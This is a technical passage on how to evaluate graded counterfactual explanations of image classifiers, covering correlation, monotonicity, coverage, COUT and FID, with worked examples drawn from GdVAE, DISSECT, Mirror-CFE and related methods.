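The X-ray classifier with two readable features has the same linear form, so the formula also works there. For the patient with a cardiothoracic ratio of 0.45 and no marker, requesting an output of 0.9 gives κ = 0.15. The marker brightens to 0.90, the ratio rises by less than 0.002, and the output is exactly 0.9.

In the GdVAE, the formula gives exactly the requested output only for the latent code z′. The decoder then turns z′ into an image, and the classifier may not recover z′ when it encodes that image. Haselhoff and colleagues add a consistency loss during training to reduce this mismatch. They also test a "global" version, which moves the code towards the average code of the opposite class instead of along w.

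They requested 19 outputs for every test image, from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and summarised the results with several measures:

- Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs of requested and obtained outputs follow a straight line.
- Spearman correlation does the same with ranks in place of values, so it measures whether higher requests tend to bring higher outputs, whatever the shape of the curve.
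- Mean squared error is the average of (obtained − requested)².
- Bin accuracy divides the outputs into 12 bins and counts how often the obtained output falls in the requested one.
- A density plot shows where the pairs cluster.

Some invented explainers help in reading these numbers. The table gives their scores on the same 19 requests.

| Output for a request c | Pearson | Spearman | Mean squared error |
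|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly c | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 + 0.5c | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.081 |
| 0 if c is below 0.5, otherwise 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.088 |
| Always 0.5 | undefined | undefined | 0.075 |
| Neighbouring requests swapped | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.002 |
| 1 for a share c of the images, 0 for the rest | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.175 |

Correlation does not measure offset or scale. An explainer that returns 0.5 + 0.5c has a perfect correlation, but its outputs never fall below 0.5, so it cannot turn an "enlarged" decision into "not enlarged". An explainer that returns only 0 or 1 still has a correlation of 0.87.

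Mean squared error detects both of these faults but has other weaknesses. Always returning 0.5, whatever the request, gives a lower error than the light switch, even though the switch changes the decision whenever it should. The error also doesn't measure whether the outputs are in the right order. In the fifth row, a request for 0.05 returns 0.10, a request for 0.10 returns 0.05, and so on in pairs. As the request rises, the output falls at every other step, yet the error is close to zero and both correlations are 0.98. Monotonicity, meaning that the output never reverses direction as the request rises, therefore needs a separate check.

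The last row extends the earlier example of a misleading average to every request. Its group averages lie exactly on the diagonal, so the plot would look perfect. But the classifier's outputs for individual images differ from those requested, with a correlation of 0.55 and an error of 0.175, both computed on individual images.

### Results for several explainers

Haselhoff and colleagues ran their test on handwritten zeros and ones and on whether faces in CelebA are smiling. The other explainers in the table include UDID, which looks for separate directions of change in a latent space, and C3LT, which learns a curved path through it. ECINN estimates a straight direction from the average codes of the two classes. The figures are averages over four training runs.

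| Explainer | Digits: Pearson | Digits: squared error | Digits: bin accuracy | Smiling: Pearson | Smiling: squared error | Smiling: bin accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDID | 0.85 | 0.088 | 1.2% | 0.86 | 0.042 | 15.8% |
| C3LT | 0.89 | 0.063 | 3.6% | 0.90 | 0.039 | 11.8% |
| ECINN | 0.93 | 0.018 | 33.0% | 0.72 | 0.057 | 21.3% |
| Singla and colleagues' explainer, rebuilt | 0.97 | 0.005 | 44.6% | 0.94 | 0.012 | 41.9% |
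| GdVAE, local | 0.95 | 0.009 | 44.6% | 0.82 | 0.035 | 25.7% |
| GdVAE, global | 0.97 | 0.006 | 54.2% | 0.89 | 0.021 | 45.9% |

On the digits, UDID's correlation and error are almost the same as those of the invented light switch. Its bin accuracy of 1.2 per cent also fits switch-like behaviour, since an explainer that only returns values near 0 and 1 will rarely land in an intermediate bin. The correlation of 0.85 alone would probably mislead a reader into thinking that UDID followed requests fairly well.

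The density plots show the same pattern for the GdVAE. When Haselhoff and colleagues trained it without the consistency loss, the correlation on the digits was still about 0.9, but the outputs clustered near 0 and 1. They conclude that the method flips the class effectively but doesn't produce well-calibrated confidence values. Strengthening the consistency loss improved the correlation but made the images less realistic. They suggest this may be because more counterfactuals then fall near the decision boundary, where there are few real images.

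The ranking of methods can depend on the measure. For smiling, C3LT has a higher correlation than the local GdVAE (0.90 against 0.82), but its outputs land in the requested bin less than half as often. Bin accuracy has a drawback too, because it counts an output just over the edge of a bin as a complete miss.

Singla and colleagues' explainer has the lowest squared error on both tasks. Its typical error, taken as the square root, is about 0.07 for digits and 0.11 for smiling. That is accurate enough to distinguish a request for 0.3 from one for 0.7, but not always 0.5 from 0.6.

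The comparison is not entirely even. Haselhoff and colleagues replaced the adversarial generator in Singla's explainer with their own, smaller architecture. They also trained it for only 24 passes through the data, to match the other methods, and note that it improves with longer training. On the other hand, most of the competing explainers benefited from working inside the GdVAE's latent space, which training had already structured to suit counterfactuals. The digit classifier was also so confident that some output bins had no training images, which made Singla's explainer hard to train. An explainer asked for a zero that the classifier scores as 50 per cent likely to be a one may fail partly because almost no such images exist.

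These results date from 2024, and the test cannot be applied directly to some newer explainers because they accept only a target class, which leaves no requested probability to compare with the classifier's output. *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) trains a single network to carry an image from its current class to any other. Part of the training loss pushes the classifier's output towards the target class, but the user cannot request a particular probability. The user could stop the transformation halfway, but nothing in the method links the halfway point to an output of 0.5. LeapFactual, described earlier, also takes a class label. Haselhoff and colleagues had the same problem with C3LT, which originally took only a class, and had to add a loss for the requested probability before they could test it.

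### Control over the output and the features behind it

A high score on any of these measures shows that the explainer can steer the classifier's output, but not that it does so by changing the features the classifier normally uses. The training of Singla's explainer allows both kinds of mistake. The KL term rewards any change that moves the output, including an adversarial one. The discriminator rewards anything typical of real images in the requested bin, including features the classifier hardly uses, such as heart size in the hospital example.

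*DISSECT* (Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports a relevant experiment with an explainer that builds on Singla's but produces several sequences for each image, each meant to change a different feature. An additional network predicts which sequence made a change from the images before and after it. Training therefore rewards the generator for making the sequences look different from one another.

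They measure each explainer's influence on the classifier, which they call "importance", using the correlation, mean squared error and KL divergence between requested and obtained outputs. They also calculate the classifier's accuracy when counterfactuals replace the real test images, which is close to a flip rate. The KL divergence is the most sensitive of these measures to extreme failures, because it becomes infinite if the classifier returns exactly 0 when the requested output is above 0. That is probably why Singla's explainer has an infinite divergence on one set of synthetic skin images, though its mean squared error there is only 0.03.

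The most useful test of the objection uses computer-generated pictures of coloured objects. Ghandeharioun and colleagues trained a classifier to answer "yes" if the object was red or the floor was cyan. Only these two features determined the correct answer, so a full explanation of how to get a "yes" should show both. They compared DISSECT with Singla's original explainer and with a modified version that could produce two sequences.

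| Explainer | Correlation | Mean squared error | Accuracy on counterfactuals | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singla and colleagues' explainer | 0.8 | 0.09 | 98.4% | one |
| The same, with two sequences | 0.9 | 0.08 | 99.7% | one, in both sequences |
| DISSECT | 0.8 | 0.08 | 98.7% | both |

The influence measures hardly separate the three explainers, and the one with the highest correlation and accuracy shows only half of what the classifier uses. (A correlation of 0.8 to 0.9 with an error of about 0.08 is also roughly what a light switch would produce. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that gradual sequences may not be very informative on such simple pictures.)

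A test on faces had a similar result. The researchers trained a smile classifier on images in which every smiling person had blond hair or a fringe and no one else had either. The correlations were almost equal, at 0.85 for Singla's explainer, 0.86 for its modified version and 0.84 for DISSECT, even though the explanations differed. One of DISSECT's two sequences mainly turned the hair blond and the other mainly added a fringe, while both sequences from the modified explainer made the same change. On the synthetic skin images, however, DISSECT both revealed more of the relevant features and had better influence scores, including an accuracy on counterfactuals of 97.8 per cent against 80.7 per cent for Singla's explainer.

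This evidence supports one part of the objection, that an explainer can follow requests well while leaving out a feature the classifier uses. It does not show an explainer presenting a feature as relevant when the classifier doesn't use it, because the colour that Singla's explainer changed in the test with coloured objects did affect the decision.

The test does provide some information about the classifier. To reach outputs of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on request from many different starting images, an explainer must change something that the classifier responds to, and by about the right amount. With the hospital's X-rays, any anatomically possible sequence that reaches 0.9 must brighten the marker, though it may also widen the heart.

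Measuring the visible change does not remove this ambiguity. In the 2019 study, Singla and colleagues outlined the heart in their counterfactuals and found that its average size increased with the requested output. This shows that the explainer enlarges hearts, and they take it as agreement with the medical definition of cardiomegaly. But an explainer trained on X-rays where large hearts and high outputs occur together could produce the same trend even if the classifier relied on something else. Undoing only the change to the heart, as in the earlier table, would distinguish these cases.

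A poor result is easier to interpret. If the requested output is 0.6 and the classifier scores the explainer's image 0.95, the image does not show what a prediction of 0.6 looks like, no matter how realistic it is or which features changed.

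## Monotonicity, smoothness and coverage along a sequence

A person viewing a graded explanation sees one sequence of images made from the same original. Averages over a test set don't show whether that sequence is orderly, so each sequence needs its own measures. Let y₁, …, yₙ be the classifier's outputs for the n images, in the order of their requests.

- The share of reversed steps is the number of steps at which the output falls although the request rises, divided by n − 1. A monotonic sequence scores 0.
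- Spearman correlation equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n³ − n) when there are no ties, where d is the difference between an output's rank and its request's rank.
- The largest jump is the highest value of |yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ|. A smooth sequence has a low one.
- The output range is the highest output minus the lowest.
- The share of occupied bins divides the interval from 0 to 1 into equal bins and counts those that contain at least one output.

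Spearman correlation is the published measure from the GdVAE tests. The other four are ad hoc definitions for the example below and don't come from the papers on explainers. The last two measure range coverage.

### Four sequences for the same requests

Suppose four explainers each receive the requests 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for the same X-ray. The table uses five bins, each 0.2 wide.

| Sequence | Outputs | Reversed steps | Spearman | Largest jump | Range | Occupied bins |
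|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12, 0.28, 0.51, 0.69, 0.91 | 0 of 4 | 1.0 | 0.23 | 0.79 | 5 of 5 |
| B | 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.97, 0.98 | 0 of 4 | 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 2 of 5 |
| C | 0.12, 0.55, 0.35, 0.72, 0.88 | 1 of 4 | 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 5 of 5 |
| D | 0.42, 0.46, 0.50, 0.54, 0.58 | 0 of 4 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 1 of 5 |

Only A does what was requested. B is monotonic and has the widest range, but nearly all of its change happens in one step of 0.93. D is monotonic and very smooth, with perfect Spearman and Pearson correlations, but it covers only 0.16 of the range. C has a correlation of 0.9, but its output crosses 0.5 three times, so the decision changes to "enlarged", back to "not enlarged" and then to "enlarged" again.

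B would come out ahead in a test that compares only the first and last images. All four sequences flip the decision, but only B exceeds the 0.8 margin in Singla and colleagues' validity score, which A misses by 0.01.

The number of images affects some of these measures. Swapping two neighbouring outputs lowers the Spearman correlation to 0.90 in a sequence of five, but only to 0.99 in a sequence of ten. The largest jump also tends to shrink with more images, because consecutive images differ less. The size of a reversal is worth reporting too, since C's fall of 0.20 matters more than a fall of 0.01.

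Averaging can hide reversals completely. Suppose C is averaged with a second sequence whose outputs are 0.08, 0.05, 0.65, 0.68 and 0.92, which falls at its first step. The averages are exactly 0.10, 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90, so a plot of group averages, like Singla and colleagues', would show a perfect diagonal although neither sequence is monotonic. A reversal in the average, however, does show that at least one sequence reverses, because monotonic sequences always have a monotonic average.

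Ghandeharioun and colleagues want the output to change monotonically and the image to change smoothly as the requested probability rises. They measure monotonicity through correlations, which C shows to be an indirect test. One of their comparison methods produced only images with an output of 0, so its correlations are undefined. Monotonicity is also hard to achieve. They tried several ways of training variational autoencoders, a type of generative model, so that moving along one latent dimension would steadily raise the classifier's output, and report that this hardly ever happened.

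### Equal steps in the output and in the image

B's jump of 0.93 is clearly a fault if someone requested outputs of 0.3 and 0.5. But if nobody requested specific outputs and the five images brighten the hospital's marker in equal steps, the jump may be accurate. When faint markers have no effect on the classifier's output and bright ones have a strong effect, the output does jump, and a gentle slope would misrepresent it.

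Spacing the images by output can mislead in the opposite way. When a classifier switches abruptly, the images with outputs of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 all lie in a narrow range near the boundary, where the marker brightens only slightly from one image to the next. Any large visible change must then be in a feature the classifier hardly uses, such as the width of the heart, and the viewer may again mistake it for the cause.

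An output jump therefore needs to be read together with the image change that produced it. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, measure the smoothness of the images themselves with the average LPIPS distance between neighbours:

(1/T) Σ LPIPS(xₜ, xₜ₊₁), summed over the T steps.

The average distance between consecutive outputs doesn't indicate whether the steps are even, although a low value has been interpreted as gradual change. For example, distances of 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 have the same average as 0.01, 0.01, 0.17 and 0.01. For a monotonic sequence of outputs, the average step is the range divided by the number of steps, so the largest jump is more informative.

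Their explainer, Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics (PCG), does encourage even spacing, because it minimises squared distances. The squares of the four equal steps above sum to 0.010, and those of the uneven steps sum to 0.029. PCG starts with a straight line of latent codes between the original and a real example of the target class. It first adjusts the codes in between so that neighbouring images have similar features in a separate network trained to resist adversarial changes. Then it also moves the end of the path, adding a loss that keeps the last image in the target class.

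That loss applies only to the last image. Nothing in the method smooths the classifier's outputs along the way, so a sudden jump between evenly spaced images would be fairly good evidence that the classifier itself changes abruptly. But the even spacing depends on how the separate network measures similarity. In the examples Zaher and colleagues show, straight latent paths and paths based on pixel distance produce odd blends in the middle. Using features from an ordinary network reduces these blends, and using features from the robust network largely removes them.

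### Spacing by latent distance

The simplest alternative is to move through a latent space in equal steps. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, do this for chest X-rays with an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a code z with an encoder E and rebuilds it with a decoder D. They train it separately from the classifier. Their explainer computes one gradient and follows it in a straight line:

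z_λ = z + λ · ∂f(D(z))/∂z, with the image x′_λ = D(z_λ).

Equal steps in λ move the code equal distances in the latent space, but the distance is proportional to the length of the gradient. Cohen and colleagues also found that the useful range of λ depends on the decoder, and that the smoothness of the transitions depends on the autoencoder. With a large code, the transitions were not smooth and the changes seemed unrelated to the disease. With a smaller code, the heart visibly changed size, but if the code was too small, details such as the ribs disappeared. They chose a code of 4,608 numbers.

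Cohen and colleagues plotted the outputs of three classifiers along such paths, using the same X-ray and autoencoder for each. The curves were smooth but differed between classifiers, and the team took the smoothness as a sign of a good representation. Smoothness is some evidence of that, but a classifier that switches abruptly should produce a steep curve even in an excellent latent space.

How an explainer chooses the ends of a sequence also affects its scores. Cohen and colleagues extend each sequence until the prediction has fallen by 30 per cent in one direction and risen by 5 per cent in the other. They allow a larger fall because they found the disease easiest to see when the images removed it. A prediction that starts at 0.9 then falls to about 0.6, so the whole sequence can stay on one side of the boundary. Their pseudocode also stops the downward search when the prediction starts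 to rise again, so a low share of reversed steps partly reflects the stopping rule.

Compressing and rebuilding an X-ray changes the classifier's output before the explainer has shifted anything. Cohen and colleagues measured this on 500 images for each combination of classifier, finding and label. The output fell by an average of 0.12 for images with the disease and 0.04 for those without. For one classifier, the average output for X-rays with pleural effusion fell from 0.54 to 0.32. A sequence should therefore start from the rebuilt image, with the original's output reported next to it. Otherwise a viewer may attribute the first jump in output to a visible change that had little to do with it.

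Diffusion explainers produce another sequence, the intermediate images from successive denoising steps. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023), which introduced the explainer LDCE, shows such images and reports that large shapes change first and textures later. This order probably comes mostly from how diffusion models build images, so it is not good evidence that the classifier responds to shape before texture.

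### Moving through the classifier's own features

Mirror-CFE, from Chowdhury and colleagues, spaces its images by distance in the classifier's feature space. Most image classifiers turn an image into a list of features z, then apply one linear layer to score each class. For two classes, the difference between the scores is w · z + b, where w is the target class's weights minus the source class's. The boundary in feature space is the flat surface where w · z + b = 0.

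Mirror-CFE treats this surface as a mirror. Starting from the original's features z₀, it moves straight towards the mirror and out the other side:

z_k = z₀ − 2k · ((w · z₀ + b) / (w · w)) · w.

At k = 0.5 the features lie on the boundary, and at k = 1 they are the mirror image of the original. (The published equation leaves out one division by the length of w, without which the features would generally miss the boundary at k = 0.5.) Substituting z_k into the score gives

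w · z_k + b = (1 − 2k)(w · z₀ + b).

Equal steps in k therefore cover equal feature distances and change the score by equal amounts, but they change the probability by unequal amounts because it is an S-shaped function of the score. The next table compares our example patient, whose score is −3.2, with a patient whose classification is more confident, with a score of −10.

| k | Output, starting score −3.2 | Output, starting score −10 |
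|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Both columns use the same method, but the largest jump is 0.33 in the first and 0.49 in the second. This difference reflects the classifier's confidence, and a good explanation should show it.

The formula also converts one spacing into the other. The k that produces an output c is ½(1 − log(c/(1 − c)) / (w · z₀ + b)). For the first patient, the requests 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 need k values of 0.16, 0.37, 0.50, 0.63 and 0.84. For the second, they need 0.39, 0.46, 0.50, 0.54 and 0.61, so all five images come from the middle 22 per cent of the path. Showing k next to each output would let a viewer see how abrupt the change is, whichever spacing the explainer uses.

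This is exact only for the features. A generator has to turn each z_k into an image, and the classifier may extract slightly different features from that image. Some points on the path may not correspond to any possible image. In our two-feature example, the patient's reflection has a marker brightness of 1.07, above the maximum of 1.

Chowdhury and colleagues train the generator with several losses to keep the images consistent with the features. One penalises any difference between the class probabilities intended for z_k and those the classifier gives the image. Another, the triangulation loss, pushes distances between images towards roughly the same proportions as distances between features. If z_k is twice as far from a target example as from the original, the generated image should also be twice as far from that example as from the original, within a tolerance of 20 per cent. They introduced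 this loss because a simpler penalty on distance from the original produced images that changed class without visibly changing.

The obtained confidence was close to the intended one, with an average difference of 0.014 for handwritten digits, 0.024 for pictures of clothing and 0.015 for blood cells. However, these averages may understate the error for middle outputs. With a starting score of −10 and eleven equal steps from k = 0 to k = 1, eight of the intended outputs are below 0.05 or above 0.95, where a generator is unlikely to make large errors. Even with errors of 0.08 on the other three, the average could be only 0.022. Reporting the error separately for middle outputs would show how large it is there.

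The pixels follow the features less closely. The table compares the average pixel distance from the original to the first image past the boundary with the distance from the original to the reflection.

| Images | First past the boundary | Reflection | First as a share of reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.16 | 0.26 | about 60% |
| Clothing | 0.12 | 0.25 | about 50% |
| Blood cells | 0.05 | 0.14 | about 35% |
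| Faces, mouth closed or slightly open | 0.08 | 0.08 | about 100% |

In feature space, the first image past the boundary is a little more than halfway to the reflection. The pixel change in the clothing images matches this, but for blood cells nearly two-thirds of the pixel change comes after the decision has switched. Chowdhury and colleagues describe the first counterfactual in their blood-cell example as adversarial and say a visible change appears only as k approaches 1. Someone watching that animation would naturally assume that the decision switches when the cell visibly changes, although it has already switched by then.

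The faces probably have a different problem. When Chowdhury and colleagues passed the original's detailed features to the generator unedited, the pixel distance was still 0.07, but only 3 per cent of the decisions flipped. Most of the 0.08 therefore probably comes from reconstruction error, which stays about the same along the whole sequence.

Part of the visible progression also comes from the explainer's design. A mask limits which regions of the image may change, and its threshold falls as k rises, so the permitted area grows. A change that spreads outwards might therefore be following the mask. In one published animation, a 4 that the classifier had mistaken for a 9 becomes a clearer 4, and the confidence rises sharply when the top of the digit bends, at a k of nearly 0.8. In feature space, however, the probability rises fastest at k = 0.5. The delay probably arises when the generator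 converts features into pixels, so the timing of the rise in the animation is weak evidence of where the classifier itself switches.

### COUT: pasting in the changed pixels

Many explainers return a single counterfactual, which leaves no sequence to measure. Counterfactual Transition, or COUT, which Khorram and Fuxin introduced in 2022, constructs one from the original and the counterfactual. As *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* sets it out, the calculation has four steps:

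1. Rank the pixels by how much they differ between the two images.
2. Paste the counterfactual's pixels into the original in batches, starting with the largest differences.
3. After each batch, record the classifier's probabilities for the original class and the target class.
4. Average each probability over the transition, and subtract the original class's average from the target's.

For T batches, the average for a class y is the area under its curve,

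AUPC(y) = (1/T) Σ ½(f_y(xₜ) + f_y(xₜ₊₁)),

and COUT = AUPC(target) − AUPC(original). The score lies between −1 and 1. It is high when a few heavily changed pixels are enough to switch the decision.

Suppose the earlier wide-hearted X-ray with a faint marker has only two batches of pixels, one for each feature. If the marker's pixels changed most, they go in first, the target's probability runs 0.04, 0.60, 0.73, and COUT is −0.02. If the heart's pixels changed most, they go in first, the probability runs 0.04, 0.07, 0.73, and COUT is −0.55. COUT is therefore lower when the counterfactual's largest changes are to a feature the classifier hardly uses. In this respect it tests the content of an explanation, which cannot be tested from the outputs of a finished sequence.

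The score also rises with the classifier's confidence in the counterfactual. If the first of many batches switched the decision and the rest changed nothing, a counterfactual with a final output of 0.55 would score about 0.10 and one with 0.99 about 0.98, even if both changed the same few pixels. This may explain some of the results that *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* reports for smiling in CelebA-HQ. The last column counts the facial attributes that changed, according to a separate face-recognition network.

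| Explainer | COUT | Attributes changed |
|---|---|---|
| DiME | 0.65 | 2.63 |
| ACE, L2 penalty | 0.59 | 1.87 |
| ACE, L1 penalty | 0.55 | 1.56 |
| LDCE | 0.34 | 2.44 |

The paper calls COUT a measure of sparsity, meaning that few things change, but DiME, which has the best COUT score, changes the most attributes. DiME also tends to push the classifier's confidence further than ACE does, as Weng and colleagues found on a similar task. Papers should therefore report the final output alongside the COUT score. Researchers still use the measure in its original form, for example in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025).

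A more basic objection is that the composites are unnatural. Halfway through the transition, a face may have scattered pixels from a smile on top of a closed mouth. The classifier's training data contained nothing like this, so its outputs may reflect the broken texture more than the smile. The two ends of the curve are unaffected, but COUT also depends on the points in between. Pasting in whole regions, as Saifullah and colleagues do to refine document counterfactuals, would reduce the problem but not remove it. A very low COUT is hard to interpret for the same reason. The classifier may use none of the most heavily changed pixels, or it may respond to them only once all of them are present and form a recognizable feature.

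Zaher and colleagues have another reason for abandoning the pixel version. They argue that its curves can look favourable even when a counterfactual relies on fragile, adversarial changes. Their replacement divides the rise in the target class's score by the distance between the two images in the classifier's last layer of features:

(increase in target score) / (‖change in features‖ + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This avoids composites and is cheaper to compute. But it uses only the original and the counterfactual, so it no longer measures a transition. If a single linear layer turns the features into scores, the ratio is essentially the length of the target class's weights times the cosine of the angle between those weights and the feature change. It shows how directly the features moved towards a higher target score. Jumps and reversals on the way have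 no effect on it.

### Empty bins in the middle

B occupies only two of the five bins, which could be due to the explainer or the classifier. Mirror-CFE's formula helps distinguish between these causes. For a starting score s with |s| > 2.2, outputs between 0.1 and 0.9 take up 2.2/|s| of the path. That is 69 per cent for a score of −3.2, 22 per cent for −10 and 11 per cent for −20. When the classifier is very confident, five images evenly spaced in feature space can easily leave the middle bins nearly empty.

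One can check the jump by adding more images between the two on either side of it. A standard neural network's output varies continuously with the pixel values, so any continuous path from an image scored 0.04 to one scored 0.97 must pass through every output in between. If extra images on such a path fill the empty bins, the original spacing was too coarse for a steep classifier. An explainer like Singla and colleagues', which accepts ten separate bins, has no such path between its images. If its outputs skip the middle bins, the generator may have failed to learn how to produce images for them.

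The same argument shows why full coverage is easy to achieve. Even a pixel-by-pixel blend of two X-rays covers the whole range between the classifier's outputs for them. A confident classifier, like the earlier one for handwritten digits, may also have had few training images with an output near 0.5, so its outputs in the middle of the sequence may depend on chance details of training. It helps to report the sequence's coverage together with the number of real test images in each bin. A bin that the sequence misses is a smaller defect if it contains few real images than if it contains thousands.

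### Paths through a third class

With more than two classes, the target's probability can rise smoothly along the sequence while the classifier's prediction passes through a third class. Suppose a classifier gives an image scores of 4 for the source class, 0 for the target and 3 for a third class. Mirror-CFE's multi-class version looks for features that swap the first two scores and leave the others unchanged, then moves towards them in a straight line. At the halfway point the scores are 2, 2 and 3, so the source and target each have a probability of 0.21 and the third class has 0.58.

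At k values of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the target class's probability is 0.01, 0.06, 0.21, 0.47 and 0.72. This sequence has no reversals, a Spearman correlation of 1 and a largest jump of 0.26. But the classifier predicts the third class between k = 0.25 and k = 0.75, so the path crosses two decision boundaries, neither of which is the one between source and target. A viewer who saw only the target's probability would mistake the halfway image for a borderline case between the source and target classes.

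Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge the interference from other classes. With their multi-class version, 100 per cent of the final digit images and 98 per cent of the final clothing images still reached the target class, but these figures don't show which classes the sequences passed through. Recording the most probable class for every image would show this.

### One path, one crossing

The decision boundary for images is a surface with thousands of dimensions, and a sequence that crosses it once touches it at a single point. Sequence A could cover the whole range by brightening the hospital's marker, without showing any other change that would flip the decision. Ghandeharioun and colleagues criticise most earlier explainers for relying on the assumption that only one path crosses the boundary.

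In a test with coloured objects, making the object red or the floor cyan is enough to change the classifier's answer from "no" to "yes", and either change could produce a sequence with full coverage. A picture with both features needs both colours changed to get a "no", so the crossings found from "no" to "yes" can't simply be reversed to explain the change from "yes" to "no".

Restarting the explainer may or may not reveal more crossings. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* recommends using several random seeds, because different starting noise led LDCE to add or remove different features. PCG, by contrast, gave fairly similar results from different starting points. Zaher and colleagues ran it 15 times for each input, each time starting from a different example of the target class. For cats turned into dogs, the LPIPS distance between the results was only 21 per cent of the distance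 between random pairs of dogs. The figure was 22 per cent for adding a smile and 31 per cent for adding hair to a bald person.

Zaher and colleagues present the similarity of PCG's fifteen results as stability, which is useful to someone who wants one repeatable answer. But PCG repeatedly moves the end of its path to the nearest point that the classifier already assigns to the target class, which tends to make paths from different starts converge. The similarity is therefore weak evidence that only one kind of change can alter the classifier's decision. DISSECT searches for other kinds more directly because it is trained to make its sequences differ, although Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that it may not find them all.

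## Measuring image quality with FID and related scores

Researchers usually report the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) to measure whether counterfactuals look like real photographs or X-rays, which the classifier's outputs don't show. FID compares a whole set of generated images with a set of real ones, and a lower score means the two sets are more alike. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced FID to evaluate generative models. A catalogue of explanation metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists it as a way to check that counterfactuals lie close to real data, so FID is a measure of plausibility.

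### From images to a distance

The calculation has three steps:

1. Run every image through Inception, a network that learned to recognise the objects in ImageNet, and record 2,048 of its internal features.
2. For each set of images, compute the mean μ of every feature and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together.
3. Compute the distance between two Gaussian distributions with those means and covariances:

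FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½).

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The 2017 paper uses only means and covariances for practical reasons. It assumes a Gaussian because the Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, so it adds the least information beyond those two.

With a single feature, the formula reduces to

FID = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²,

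where σ is the standard deviation. If the real images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the generated ones have 0.5 and 0.6, the FID is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. The 0.25 arises because the generated images are off-centre, and the 0.16 because they are too similar to one another.

### A perfect score for changing nothing

Suppose one feature separates two equally common classes. It has a mean of 0 in class A and 2 in class B, and a variance of 1 in both. Across all the real images, the feature has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, because the difference between the class means adds 1 to the within-class variance of 1.

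An explainer that returns every image unchanged has an FID of 0 against the pooled real data, because its outputs have the same mean and variance. So does an explainer that turns every A into a perfect B and every B into a perfect A. Telling the two apart requires comparing the counterfactuals for each target with real images of one class at a time.

| Explainer | FID, pooled data | FID, target class | FID, source class |
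|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Moves every image halfway | 0.17 | 1 | 1 |
| Converts every image perfectly | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The pooled score is worst for the explainer that moves every image halfway, because its images cluster around a mean of 1 and vary too little. If the explainer receives only images from class A, the pooled FID is 1.17 whether it changes nothing or converts every image perfectly, so testing only one direction doesn't help either.

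Sevellec and colleagues report both class-specific scores for CounterFlow. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, all of its counterfactuals reached the target class, with a target-class FID of 62.5 and a source-class FID of 117.0. They also trained a version without giving the network the source and target classes, and only 8.6 per cent of its images reached the target. Its target-class FID rose to 121.7 and its source-class FID fell to 83.2, much like the explainer in the table that changes nothing. Sevellec and colleagues warn against reading such a low source-class FID as a sign of quality.

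They otherwise treat a low source-class FID as a sign that the explainer changed little. That is reasonable only alongside the target-class score, since a perfect conversion in the example has a source-class FID of 4. The two scores can't both be close to 0, because their square roots must add up to at least the square root of the FID between the classes, which is 2 here. CounterFlow does compare well with C3LT, which had a similar flip rate but produced images further from both the target class (FID 115.0) and the source class (153.4).

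Even class-specific scores don't account for which counterfactual belongs to which original. An explainer that returned a random real photograph from class B for every request would score the same as one that converted each original perfectly. Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021) make this objection in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* and recommend reporting FID together with a measure of validity. Detecting the random photographs also requires measuring how close each counterfactual is to its own original.

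### FID at the two ends of the output range

In their 2019 tests, Singla and colleagues grouped images by the classifier's output. They compared generated images that the classifier scored between 0.9 and 1 with real images in the same range, and did the same for scores between 0 and 0.1. They calculated the overall image-quality score from all the images. xGEM, the method they compared theirs with, relies on a variational autoencoder, which tends to produce blurry images.

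| Task | Explainer | Output 0.9 to 1 | Output 0 to 0.1 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | Singla and colleagues | 46.9 | 56.3 | 35.8 |
| Smiling | xGEM | 111.0 | 112.9 | 106.3 |
| Young | Singla and colleagues | 67.6 | 74.4 | 53.4 |
| Young | xGEM | 115.2 | 170.3 | 117.9 |
| Cardiomegaly | Singla and colleagues | 82.9 | 84.8 | 58.1 |
| Cardiomegaly | xGEM | 368.6 | 394.6 | 326.3 |

The gap between the explainers is large in every row and matches what a viewer would notice, since xGEM's images are blurred. FID is most useful for differences this large.

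The overall scores are harder to interpret because most are lower than the scores at both ends. This is true of Singla and colleagues' explainer on all six facial attributes they tested. For heavy makeup, the scores at the ends are 64.9 and 98.2, and the overall score is 39.2.

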